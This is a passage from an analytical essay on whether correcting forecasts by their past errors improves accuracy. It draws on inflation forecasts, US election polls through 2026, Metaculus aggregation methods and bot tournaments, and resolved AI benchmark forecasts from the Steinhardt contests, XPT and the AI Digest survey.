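| Professional Forecasters, 1978–2006 | 1.08 | 1.44 | 1.35 | 1.24 |
| Livingston, 1983–2006 | 0.77 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.92 |

Every correction made the forecasts worse, by between 15% and 38%, though none of the differences is statistically significant. The further back the analyst's average of past errors reached, the more harm the correction did. Croushore's figures imply that the professional forecasters' typical error was about 2.6 points for forecasts made up to early 1981 and about 1.0 for later ones. So the analyst was adding an average from a period of very large errors to forecasts that had become much more accurate.

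Croushore then had the analyst correct the forecasts only when a statistical test detected a bias in the recent window. With ten-year windows, the test detected a bias from 1989 until 2004, which looks long enough to exploit. The corrections still raised the professional forecasters' typical error from 1.08 to 1.12, and to 1.18 with five-year windows. Croushore's explanation is that the bias may already be changing when the test detects it, so some corrections push the forecast the wrong way. Fitting a slope as well as an average error made the forecasts much worse.

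One reason the bias takes so long to detect is that the errors overlap. Each forecast covers a year, and there is a new one every quarter, so an oil-price shock in the spring of 1973 affects the errors of five surveys in a row. The 144 forecasts typically miss by 1.61 points. If their errors were unrelated, the average error would have a standard error of 0.13, but Croushore estimates that it is 0.27. The 36 years of quarterly forecasts therefore contain about as much information about bias as 35 unrelated forecasts.

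### The surge after 2021

By 2021 the panel's recent inflation forecasts had tended to be slightly too high, so an analyst who trusted that record would have lowered the next ones. In early 2021 the panel expected prices to rise by about 2% over the following year. They rose by more than 6%, so her correction would have slightly increased the error.

The correction would have gone wrong again after the surge. Suppose five of the twenty forecasts in a five-year window were four points too low and the other fifteen were exactly right. The average error is one point, so an analyst correcting for it would add a point to every forecast for nearly four years, until the surge starts to drop out of the window. But the economists had raised their own forecasts by 2022, and inflation fell quickly in 2023.

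Croushore's 2026 simulation uses data up to January 2025, so it covers the surge. None of the corrections it tested gave a statistically significant improvement. Croushore also reviews other attempts, including Eva and Winkler (2023), who took many findings of bias across many economic variables and couldn't use any of them to improve later forecasts.

Correction has worked better on governments' first estimates of economic data, which statistical agencies later revise. Faust, Rogers and Wright (2005) found a bias in the first estimates of output in the G7 countries and used it to predict the revisions. Croushore (2019) did the same for a US measure of consumer prices. A plausible reason is that agencies follow set procedures, which can produce the same error for years, while forecasters try not to repeat a recent bad miss.

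### Weighting a panel whose members come and go

Weighting economists' forecasts by track record has done little better than correcting them for bias. In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tested it on the European Central Bank's survey, which Han and Budescu also used. They tried weights based on past performance, statistically estimated "optimal" weights, versions of those pulled towards equality, and averages that leave out extreme answers. Only a few of these beat the simple average for growth and unemployment, but the evidence for an improvement was stronger for inflation. This is roughly what theory would predict, because weights estimated from short records contain a lot of error.

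Turnover makes it harder to weight forecasters. Estimating the usual "optimal" weights requires everyone's errors for the same quarters, but economists join and leave these panels all the time. An analyst can fill the gaps with statistical estimates, or keep the weights equal and correct only the average, which exists every quarter regardless of who responds. Correcting the average worked well in simulations with members coming and going, and on a range of economic variables. This is more encouraging than Croushore's result for inflation forecasts, where the bias changed direction within a few years. The two results are compatible if forecasts of some other variables have steadier biases.

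Pooled forecasts may also have little bias to correct. Croushore cites a finding by Carlos Capistrán and Allan Timmermann that individual economists' inflation forecasts are biased, but in offsetting directions, so the average isn't biased. Correcting each economist's forecasts would repeat what averaging had already done.

### How far the polls missed, and which way

A poll measures what people intend to do when they answer, but the last polls before an election serve as forecasts. The usual measure of their error is the difference between the Democrat's lead over the Republican in the poll and in the result. *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* (2025), by a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), applies this measure to polls from the last two weeks of each campaign.

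Averaging many polls removes only the errors they don't share. The typical national presidential poll missed by 2.2 points in 2008 and by 2.6 in 2024. In 2008 the misses fell on both sides and averaged −0.1 points, so the average of the polls was almost exactly right. In 2024 nearly all the polls overstated the Democrat, by 2.5 points on average, so their average was about as wrong as a single poll.

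AAPOR gives the average polling error across all offices for each election from 2016 to 2024. For the November 2026 midterms, *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) reports that Democrats beat their polls by 3.5 points on average. That figure isn't strictly comparable, because it comes from polls in the last three weeks and a somewhat different set of contests. In the next table, a plus sign means the polls were too favourable to Democrats. The last two columns show the error that would have remained if an analyst had subtracted either the previous election's error or that of the previous election of the same kind (presidential or midterm).

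| Election | Error of the polls | After subtracting the previous election's error | After subtracting the error of the last election of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (presidential) | +3.1 | | |
| 2018 (midterm) | +0.1 | −3.0 | |
| 2020 (presidential) | +4.6 | +4.5 | +1.5 |
| 2022 (midterm) | −0.6 | −5.2 | −0.7 |
| 2024 (presidential) | +2.7 | +3.3 | −1.9 |
| 2026 (midterm) | −3.5 | −6.2 | −2.9 |

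For elections from 2018 to 2026, subtracting the previous election's error nearly doubles the polls' average error, from 2.3 points to 4.4. The correction helps only in 2020, by a tenth of a point. In 2026, already a bad year for the polls, it would have made the error much larger.

Comparing elections of the same type, such as presidential years with presidential years, cuts the average miss over the last four elections from 2.9 points to 1.8. But an analyst would have had little reason to choose that rule before seeing the pattern, and it fails on the longer record. AAPOR's national presidential errors from 2000 to 2024 were −3.3, +1.4, −0.1, −3.0, +1.0, +3.7 and +2.5. If the analyst had subtracted each error from the next presidential election's polls, the average miss from 2004 on would have risen from 1.9 points to 2.8. For polls of individual states, the average miss would have been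 2.2 points with or without the correction.

The correction would have helped in 2020 and 2024 because the polls erred in the same direction in three presidential elections in a row, which AAPOR describes as rare. Donald Trump was the Republican candidate in all three, and AAPOR says it is unclear whether the pollsters' difficulties will continue when he isn't on the ballot. Since modern polling began in the 1930s, polls have underestimated each party about equally often, so without a specific reason to think otherwise, the best guess is that the next error is equally likely to go in either direction.

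### What pollsters changed after each miss

Pollsters have long corrected their methods. According to AAPOR's *Polling Accuracy*, they stopped interviewing well before election day in 1948, and after that year's failure they continued until the day before. After 2016, many more pollsters began weighting by education, which means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the population's mix of education levels. The error across all offices still grew from 3.1 points in 2016 to 4.6 in 2020.

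Pollsters next tried political weighting, which makes the sample match the country's party affiliations or its vote at the last election. In *Weighting Polls on Party Affiliation and Past Vote*, Kennedy (2026) reports that almost 70% of national polls used it in 2024, and calls the practice controversial but says it has made polls modestly more accurate. AAPOR found that polls weighted by party did slightly better in 2024, though the firms that do this may also differ in other ways.

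We can express these changes as s, the share of the old error that has disappeared. From 2016 to 2020, s was about −0.5, because the error grew. From 2020 to 2024, s was about 0.4, so subtracting the full 2020 error would have helped a little, as the one-half rule implies. From 2024 to 2026, s was about 2.3, because the error changed sign. These values reflect both what pollsters did and changes in the electorate, and the last one compares a presidential election with a midterm. Still, an estimate of s from one pair of elections would not have been a useful guide to the next.

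### Did the correction cause the miss of 2026?

The 2026 polls look like a case of double correction. Pollsters had underestimated Trump's support in three presidential elections, and *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) describes their central challenge as accounting for Republicans missing from their samples. In 2026 they underestimated the Democrats instead, and Rothschild asks whether the efforts to fix the earlier misses contributed to the new one. Polls in Virginia had missed in the same direction a year earlier. The polling average gave the Democrat Abigail Spanberger a lead of 10.2 points, according to *How Polls Undercounted Democratic Support on Tuesday* (Draeger, 2025), and she won by about 15.

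Weighting by past vote could have done this because pollsters have to ask people how they voted, and some people don't answer correctly. Suppose that 500 people in a sample of 1,000 voted for Trump in 2024 and 500 for Kamala Harris. Ten of the Trump voters have since turned against him, plan to vote Democratic and now say they voted for Harris. Everybody else votes as before. The sample then has 510 Democratic voters and 490 Republican ones, a true Democratic lead of two points. But the pollster sees only 490 people who say they voted for Trump and weights them back up to half. This erases the lead, a two-point error caused by one Trump voter in fifty.

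In *Total Recall Bias*, Nuttycombe and Foley estimated before the election that faulty recall was making polls understate the Democrats' lead by one to two points. The final polls understated the Democratic lead in the national House vote by four or five points, so faulty recall could account for at most about half of that error.

Morris thinks that most of the rest came from pollsters' guesses about who would vote. Morris's own poll weighted all adults by their recalled 2024 vote. Those who said they would definitely vote had backed Harris over Trump by 5.2 points, compared with about 5 among people who actually voted in 2026. This group favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14. If past-vote weighting had badly distorted the sample, this group should have looked too Republican. The worst polls seem to have been those that relied most on people's voting history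 to predict turnout. Morris notes that this test can't rule out every problem with the sample, such as Trump voters who switched parties and then avoided surveys.

Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, reports that Democratic supporters were more likely than Republicans to take pre-election surveys, which seems to weaken the explanation that Democrats didn't answer the polls.

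If Morris is right, pollsters' reliance on past turnout contributed to errors in opposite directions in 2024 and 2026. In 2024 most pollsters assumed that the electorate would look much like that of 2020. Turnout then rose in counties that had backed Trump and fell in counties that had backed Joe Biden, which AAPOR thinks explains a moderate share of that year's error in favour of Democrats. In 2026 the turnout models again relied on past voting, but this time Trump's voters stayed at home. An analyst who had only the errors would see a bias that reversed, while one who also looked at the method would see that it hadn't changed and would want to know which voters were likely to turn out in the coming election.

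A pollster's track record can also reflect a lean that suited one election rather than skill. Republican-affiliated pollsters were slightly more accurate than others in 2024, but AAPOR suspects that they tend to publish numbers friendlier to Republicans in most elections, which helps whenever the average poll overstates Democratic support. The average poll didn't do so in 2022, and they had no such advantage. Weights based on the 2024 record would therefore have rewarded the lean. AtlasIntel's record is better evidence of skill, because the firm stood out for accuracy in both 2024 and 2026, when the polls erred in opposite directions. Its final 2026 poll had Democrats ahead by 14.1 points, against its projected result of 13.8. But that record covers only two elections, and AtlasIntel itself produced the 2026 ranking that put it first.

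### What carries over to AI

Results on short-range AI questions come in clumps, as election results do. AAPOR's data for 2024 cover 611 poll results in 95 contests, but the polls shared so much of their error that the whole election gives little more than one observation of the bias. Benchmark questions that a single new model settles have the same problem. Even with decades of comparable errors in economists' forecasts of the same quantity, an analyst couldn't tell from the record when to stop correcting.

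Economists learn within about a year how wrong their forecasts were and can adjust. A forecaster who predicts general AI in 2050 may wait decades, so a bias in that date could last much longer than the economists' biases did. This makes correction more attractive in principle, but until the outcome is known, the analyst can estimate the bias only from errors on short-range questions.

The worry that forecasters underestimate AI progress probably has a closer parallel in the inflation forecasts of the 1970s than in election polls. Polling errors have no natural direction, because whatever makes polls favour one party can later make them favour the other. Inflation forecasts were too low for most of a decade because inflation kept rising further than economists expected. Forecasters who expect an accelerating trend to continue only moderately will keep underestimating it for as long as it accelerates,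 and a correction helps only until the acceleration stops.

The polls also suggest it's worth finding out how forecasters arrive at their numbers. In September 2026 Morris wrote that polls might be underestimating Democrats because of how pollsters were adjusting their samples, and Nuttycombe and Foley reached a similar view before the vote. Others expected the polls to underestimate Republicans again, as in 2024. Past errors supported that guess, but the polls underestimated Democrats, as the pollsters' methods had suggested. Most AI surveys ask only for a date or a probability. If they also asked whether, and by how much, people had moved their forecasts because of earlier misses, an analyst would have some direct evidence about s before the next outcome.

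## The record of one platform: how Metaculus became less underconfident

The main error on Metaculus was underconfidence, whereas economists and pollsters mostly dealt with errors in one direction. Most of that underconfidence disappeared while analysts were still arguing about whether to extremize the crowd's forecasts. Late in 2021, one forecaster found from the platform's own calibration measure that the crowd had been 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% underconfident since. About 82% of the old error had gone, well past the one-half threshold. A correction that exactly removed the early underconfidence would have made the later forecasts roughly 18% overconfident.

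### The argument over a factor of 1.5

The forecaster raised these figures in an exchange with Jaime Sevilla, who later co-founded Epoch AI. Sevilla favoured extremizing, but the first factor they tried did slightly worse than no extremizing on about 850 resolved yes/no questions. Eric Neyman suggested a smaller one, and a factor of 1.5 then beat every other method on recent questions and also on the latest 330. Sevilla concluded that it had been a mistake to recommend one factor for every crowd, and that people should look for the factor that would have suited the same community's past questions.

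The other forecaster disagreed with this conclusion. Unless a crowd is perfectly calibrated, some factor will improve its old forecasts, so finding one is weak evidence that it will help on the next questions. The crowd had also just lost most of its underconfidence, so it was risky to assume the rest would last. And Metaculus users can see the community forecast, so they share more evidence than forecasters who work in private, and their pool needs less extremizing.

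Sevilla still thought there was about a 70% chance that a factor refitted to the last 100 resolved questions would beat the plain average of log odds over the next 100. His main reason was that a community's confidence should change gradually, so its recent underconfidence should be a fair guide to the near future. The other forecaster tested the rule on past data, refitting the factor as each question resolved. Over the last 200 or so questions, the refitted factor did only marginally better than the plain average and the median. The forecaster offered to bet against Sevilla at 70%.

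They disagreed mostly about how fast a community adjusts. The other forecaster found Sevilla's point about gradual change the most persuasive. The crowd had taken about five years to become less underconfident, and if losing the rest took another five, a recent correction factor would stay useful for a while. If people adjusted at once, the next error would be very hard to predict.

But even if Sevilla was right about the speed, refitting the factor could have improved the forecasts only slightly. If the forecasts are all 70% or 30%, a slope fitted to 100 questions is typically off by about 0.26, so refitting helps only if the crowd needs a factor above about 1.26. If it needs 1.1, leaving the forecasts alone makes the Brier score 0.0003 worse than the correct factor would, and using the fitted factor makes it about 0.002 worse. Real Metaculus forecasts are often further from 50%, which makes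 the slope easier to estimate, but with an error as small as 4% the two methods should be hard to tell apart over 100 questions.

### Old forecasts mattered more than timid ones

Sevilla soon published a larger comparison, on 899 resolved questions. These are some of the Brier scores:

| Pooling method | All forecasts count equally | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.122 |
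| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Average of log odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Average of log odds, extremized | 0.126 | 0.111 |

Sevilla chose the extremizing factors in the last row, 1.50 and 1.55, after seeing the outcomes, so the row overstates the benefit of extremizing. The 899 questions also include questions from before 2020, when the crowd was much more underconfident.

Even so, extremizing improved the score by only about 0.005, while giving recent forecasts more weight improved every method by about 0.015. Metaculus numbers the forecasts on a question from oldest to newest and gives forecast n a weight proportional to e^√n. With 100 forecasts, the newest counts nearly three times as much as the one twenty places behind it. This weighting assumes that newer forecasts contain more information, which is safer than assuming that the crowd will stay as underconfident as it used to be.

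Metaculus now also withdraws a prediction after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user renews it or changes that setting, so old forecasts drop out of the median sooner than they would have in 2021. Any correction factor fitted to the earlier record was fitted to medians that included more stale forecasts, and some of the underconfidence in those medians may have come from people who had stopped paying attention.

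### Why the crowd changed

The forecaster who reported the improvement guessed that either the average user had become more skilled or having more users had improved the pooled forecast. Later data fit both guesses weakly. Among 1,374 questions resolved by March 2023, newer questions had somewhat better Brier scores (a correlation of −0.14), and so did questions with more forecasters (−0.08). Easier questions could produce the same pattern, and Brier scores also depend on things other than calibration.

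If Metaculus became less underconfident because the same people learned from their own scores, they learned much more than the volunteers in the ACE tournaments, whose calibration barely improved with another year of scored forecasting. One difference is that Metaculus publishes the whole crowd's calibration. A small bias is much easier to see in the crowd's median forecasts over several hundred questions than in one person's results, and anyone who sees it can make their next forecasts bolder. Turnover among forecasters could also have reduced the underconfidence without anyone learning.

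### The correction for overrating "yes"

Another correction for Metaculus went out of date at about the same time. Users had tended to give "yes" too high a probability. Many questions ask whether an event people are talking about will happen, and most such events don't.

In October 2021, Sevilla recommended pooling the forecasts of crowds with this habit by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities, the nth root of the product of n probabilities. If two people say 10% and 60%, the geometric mean is 24%, whereas averaging their log odds gives 29%. The method treats "yes" and "no" differently. The same two people give "no" 90% and 40%, and the geometric mean of those is 60%, so the pooled chances of "yes" and "no" add up to only 84%, and the missing 16 percentage points lower the forecast for "yes".

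This method worked better than averaging log odds on the early data. When Sevilla swapped "yes" and "no" on 860 questions, the method did much worse, which confirmed that its advantage came from lowering the forecasts. He later reran the original test on newer data, found the advantage had disappeared, and withdrew the recommendation.

The crowd may have stopped overrating "yes", but underconfidence could also explain why lowering its forecasts worked early on and failed later. Suppose a crowd gives 30% to eighty questions and 70% to twenty, when the right figures are 15% and 85%. It expects 38 events and 29 happen. The crowd seems to overrate "yes", and lowering all its forecasts would improve its score, but its only error is underconfidence on a set of questions where most events are unlikely. Once the crowd is no longer underconfident, lowering its forecasts no longer helps.

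One of Sevilla's other results fits this explanation. His best method extremized away from 36%, the share of the questions that had resolved "yes", and scored 0.106, which was better than the 0.111 it scored when extremizing away from 50%. With about 80 forecasters his factor is 1.72, and extremizing away from 36% by that much raises a forecast of 50% to 60%. If the crowd simply overrated "yes", raising that forecast would be the wrong correction, yet the version that raised it scored better. This evidence is limited because Sevilla could know the 36% only after the questions had resolved.

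That middle point may have moved since. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, about 70% of the questions on the site's main feed resolve "no", so about 30% resolve "yes". Extremizing away from 30% would turn the same 50% forecast into 65%.

### The Metaculus Prediction

For years Metaculus calculated a second pooled forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, that included these corrections. It adjusted each user's forecasts for calibration, gave more weight to users with higher reputation scores, and extremized the result. Each user's reputation score started at −0.5 and changed whenever a question they had answered resolved, according to how many points they had earned compared with the other people who answered it.

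The Metaculus Prediction was usually a little more accurate than the plain community forecast. On all questions up to March 2023, scored over the whole time that each was open, it had a Brier score of 0.120, against 0.126 for the community. But for questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus gives scores of 0.107 and 0.108, so the advantage that year was almost zero. The forecaster who argued with Sevilla had noticed late in 2021 that the Metaculus Prediction was no longer the best method on recent questions. We would expect the advantage to shrink if part of it came from correcting underconfidence that was disappearing, though a few questions could change a gap this small.

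On questions about AI the advantage was larger, at least for those with yes/no answers. In a 2023 study, Metaculus scored both forecasts on every AI question that had resolved. There were 64 yes/no questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, and 88 questions that asked for a number or a date, with 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 users. Lower scores are better:

| Forecast | Yes/no questions (Brier) | Numerical questions (CRPS) |
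|---|---|---|
| Community forecast | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Knowing nothing | 0.250 | 0.172 |

CRPS, the continuous ranked probability score, extends the Brier score to numerical forecasts. It treats each forecast as a series of yes/no questions ("Will the answer be below 10? Below 11?") and averages their Brier scores. The "knowing nothing" row shows the scores from answering 50% to every yes/no question and spreading the probability evenly over the possible range of every numerical one.

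Metaculus published the study partly to answer a claim that its AI forecasts were "near chance", based on a score of 0.237 for a smaller set of questions. A score of 0.207 is clearly better than 0.25, and about what a calibrated forecaster would get by answering 29% or 71% every time. Metaculus staff also simulated outcomes assuming the community's probabilities were exactly right, and nearly a quarter of the simulations gave a score worse than 0.207. So 64 questions are too few to show whether the community was underconfident about AI, and they give only modest evidence that correcting its forecasts helped.

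The correction made forecasts less accurate on the numerical questions, where the Metaculus Prediction's error score was 7% worse than the community's. One of the study's authors explained in a comment that the community had been overconfident on the numerical AI questions where it did worst, and that extremizing had increased this overconfidence. On a logarithmic score, where higher is better, the community got 0.969 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.842. The author attributed this larger gap to the logarithmic score penalizing overconfidence more harshly than CRPS does.

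Suppose a crowd's forecast of some quantity has a standard deviation of 10, but its errors have a standard deviation of 15. An algorithm designed to correct underconfidence narrows the forecast's standard deviation to 8. The expected CRPS gets about 4% worse, rising from 8.7 to 9.1, and the logarithmic score's penalty for being too narrow almost triples, from 0.22 to 0.63. The same community, forecasting about the same technology in the same years, may have needed extremizing on one type of question and the opposite on another. This matters for AI because forecasts of when something will happen are numerical.

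Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024. Users can still look it up in a tool called the Aggregation Explorer, but the site's official forecast is the recency-weighted median. Metaculus doesn't say why it made the change. According to Metaculus, it also rewrote the whole site and made the code open source that year. One guess is that it used the rewrite to drop a complicated model that added little. The retirement isn't evidence that the corrections had stopped working.

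### The best few against the whole crowd

The Metaculus Prediction kept everybody in the pool and varied their weights. A cruder way to use track records is to keep only the best forecasters. A Metaculus employee tested this on 1,033 yes/no questions that had at least 50 forecasters each. For every question, the employee ranked users by their reputation before the question opened, so that hindsight did not affect the ranking, and then pooled the forecasts of the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 users with the site's own recency-weighted median.

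None of these groups clearly beat the whole crowd, and on questions with at least 100 forecasters, all of them did worse on average. The top five were less accurate than even the pool of everyone else. Larger groups did better, and those with 20 or more members beat the pool of everyone else on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters. Randomly chosen groups of the same size did much worse than the top groups, so reputation was related to skill. The Metaculus Prediction beat the whole crowd in most comparisons, which suggests that past performance was more useful for weighting forecasters than for excluding them.

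Removing the users with the worst reputations didn't help either, and the crowd did slightly worse without them. Those users may have been mostly newcomers, since everyone starts with a reputation just below zero, and some of them presumably knew things the regulars didn't.

In the ACE tournaments, by contrast, the average of the five people with the best records beat a crowd of hundreds. Some of the difference in results probably comes from how the best forecasters were chosen. Powell and colleagues used each person's record on all the other questions, including later ones, while the Metaculus test was based only on what was known at the time. People also gain Metaculus reputation by taking part, so a high score may reflect activity as well as accuracy.

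The scoring also favoured large crowds because Metaculus averages a forecast's score over the whole time a question is open. If five excellent forecasters answer in the first week and don't come back, their median will be outdated a year later, while a crowd of 200 will keep getting new forecasts. This probably matters for AI panels too, since a small expert group that meets once may beat a crowd that day but fall behind it over the following year.

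### AI forecasting programs

In Metaculus's tournaments for AI forecasting programs, or bots, the best few did beat the crowd. The tournaments compare the bots with a team of ten Metaculus Pro Forecasters, whom the platform picks for their records and clear explanations of their reasoning. The head-to-head score on a yes/no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome, so a score of 0 is a tie.

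*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the top ten bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, practically a tie, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A team would get that second score on a yes/no question by giving 71% to an outcome to which the professionals gave 80%. Teams of 30 or more bots also did worse than the top ten. In the spring round, too, teams of up to ten did about equally well and larger teams did worse.

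In the spring, Metaculus ranked the bots on 198 scored questions that the professionals hadn't answered, then tested the ten best on 99 others. It has chosen its bot teams this way since early 2025. If it had picked the ten by their scores against the professionals, luck would have inflated the result. Because the ranking questions and the test questions came from the same few months, the result shows that skill carries over from one question to another, but not that a bot that did well last season will do well in the next.

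Track records are unusually useful in these tournaments. The bots answer nearly all of the same questions at the same times, so after one season each has a record of a couple of hundred forecasts that can be compared directly with the others'. Human users choose their questions, and their records build up over years. The bots also differ a lot in quality, which makes selecting the best more useful. And they probably add less separate knowledge to the pool than people do, because many of them use the same few language models and similar news searches. Metaculus entered 65 bots in the spring, and they generally used the same prompt. In the human crowd, the median benefits from people who know different things, so even a user with a mediocre record can be worth keeping.

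The bots' track record also went out of date quickly. The bot team scored −20.03 against the professionals in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in early 2026. A joint pool of bots and professionals weighted by the 2025 results would have given the bots far too little weight less than a year later.

Bot makers also have to decide whether to correct their own forecasts. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), most winning bots pool several forecasts and calibrate them afterwards. But the 37 bot makers surveyed in *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers Spring 2026* disagree about extremizing and later calibration. Many of them can't run careful comparisons, so some of the advice is closer to opinion than to a finding. Their bots' errors can also change abruptly, because tournament rules let them switch to a newer language model mid-season. A slope fitted to the old model's forecasts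 may be wrong for the new one from its first question.

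## AI forecasts that can now be checked

Forecasters have made numerical predictions about AI for specific dates since at least 2021, and many of those dates have passed. We can go through the predictions in order and check whether correcting each forecast by the previous group's error would have made it more accurate. Sometimes the correction would have helped a lot, and sometimes it would have doubled the error.

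### Two contests and a tournament

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional forecasters how well the best AI models would do on two tests by June 2022. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports the results. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, the forecasters predicted 12.7%, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored about 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, they predicted that the top score would rise from 44% to 57.1%, but it rose to 67.5%. The forecasts in Steinhardt's follow-up contest for 2023 were also too low.

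Adding the first contest's error to the second contest's forecasts would therefore have moved them in the right direction. It's less clear how much an analyst should have added, because on the log odds scale the forecasters missed by 0.44 on MMLU and by 1.94 on MATH, more than four times as much.

The error also varied across AI questions. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on benchmarks. But they overestimated growth in computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the milestones that AI researchers had predicted dates for in a 2016 survey and concluded that, overall, the researchers had got the pace about right.

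From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics went through four stages of forecasting and debate. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

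By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI results that then happened. The columns marked "extremized" apply the factor of 1.73 to log odds, moving each forecast away from 50%:

| Result | Super-forecasters | Extremized | Domain experts | Extremized |
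|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 1.9% | 21.4% | 9.5% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 1.2% | 25.0% | 13.0% |
| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 8.4% | 43.5% | 38.9% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 0.2% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 2.9% | 24.6% | 15.8% |

Extremizing makes all eight forecasts worse, because it moves them further from 50% and all of them were on the wrong side of it. Even the superforecasters' best forecast, 20.1% for QuALITY, falls to about 8%. These forecasters may also have been underconfident, as pools often are, but they leaned too far towards slow progress for extremizing to help.

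A lower middle point wouldn't have solved the problem. Extremizing away from 10% raises the superforecasters' 20.1% to 31%, but it lowers their 7.2% to 5.6%. To raise all four forecasts, the middle point would have to be below 2.3%. These forecasts needed an upward shift, but four questions give a poor estimate of its size. All four results happened, so a larger shift always fits them better.

The Olympiad question also makes the record look slightly worse than it was. It asked what year AI would win gold, so it could resolve by 2025 only if AI won early. Without it, the averages are still low, at 12.2% for superforecasters and 30.0% for experts.

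### Progress in general was no faster than forecast

Forecasters overestimated technological progress on the XPT's climate questions, though the AI results alone might suggest that they tend to underestimate it. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Adjusting for a general tendency to underestimate technological progress would have made all four forecasts worse.

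The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate. This made the AI experts more accurate than the superforecasters and the climate experts less accurate, so weighting forecasters by their track record in one field would have favored the less accurate group in the other. Over all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of XPT participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which isn't statistically significant. Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no relation to their estimates of long-term risk.

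The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that the median beat an algorithm that simply extended current trends. Many of the questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly, which suit such an algorithm.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024 the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers of 421 people. Most had come through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, far sooner than most researchers did. These are the medians for the numerical questions:

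| Question | Latest figure given to forecasters | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
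| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were about right overall, with one clearly too high and two too low. Suppose an analyst had instead corrected them with an error from Steinhardt's first contest, in log odds:

| Benchmark | Forecast | With the MMLU error added | With the MATH error added | Result |
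|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 92% | 98% | 81% |
| Cybench | 62% | 72% | 92% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 70% | 91% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 51% | 82% | 41% |
| Average miss, in points | 10 | 9 | 22 | |

The smaller correction, based on the MMLU error, would have helped slightly, and the larger one, based on the MATH error, would have more than doubled the average miss. Under the one-half rule, a correction helps only if less than half of the original error has disappeared. The survey's forecasts were too low by 0.27 in log odds on average, so about 40% of the MMLU error had disappeared and about 86% of the MATH error.

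Those percentages don't show learning, since these weren't Steinhardt's forecasters. The survey does include one clear case of people reacting quickly to news. About a week after it opened to some of its earliest forecasters, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the record had been 2%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that was already above the median forecast for a year later. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher numbers. Adding the early group's error to the late group's forecasts would have corrected for the same error twice, a few weeks after it came to light.

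The revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure. Epoch AI attributes part of the error to the starting figure, which included an out-of-date number for OpenAI. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but even tripling from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8 times. Respondents also expected public concern to rise to about three times its actual level. So the same group's forecasts, made at the same time, needed a large upward correction for revenue, a large downward one for public concern, and little or none for benchmarks.

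The survey also included yes/no questions about whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its own models' dangerous abilities. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. Extremizing by a factor of 1.73 would have improved the first two forecasts but hurt the third by more, worsening the average Brier score from 0.26 to 0.28.

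It would also have been hard to identify which forecasters to weight more heavily. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected them later. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff, who expect very rapid progress, placed 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did worst on benchmarks where they had overestimated progress.

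### AI 2027 and the correction its authors apply to themselves

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The scenario includes many numbers that can be checked. To correct for bias, the project planned to measure past error as the pace of real events relative to the scenario, then speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast accordingly.

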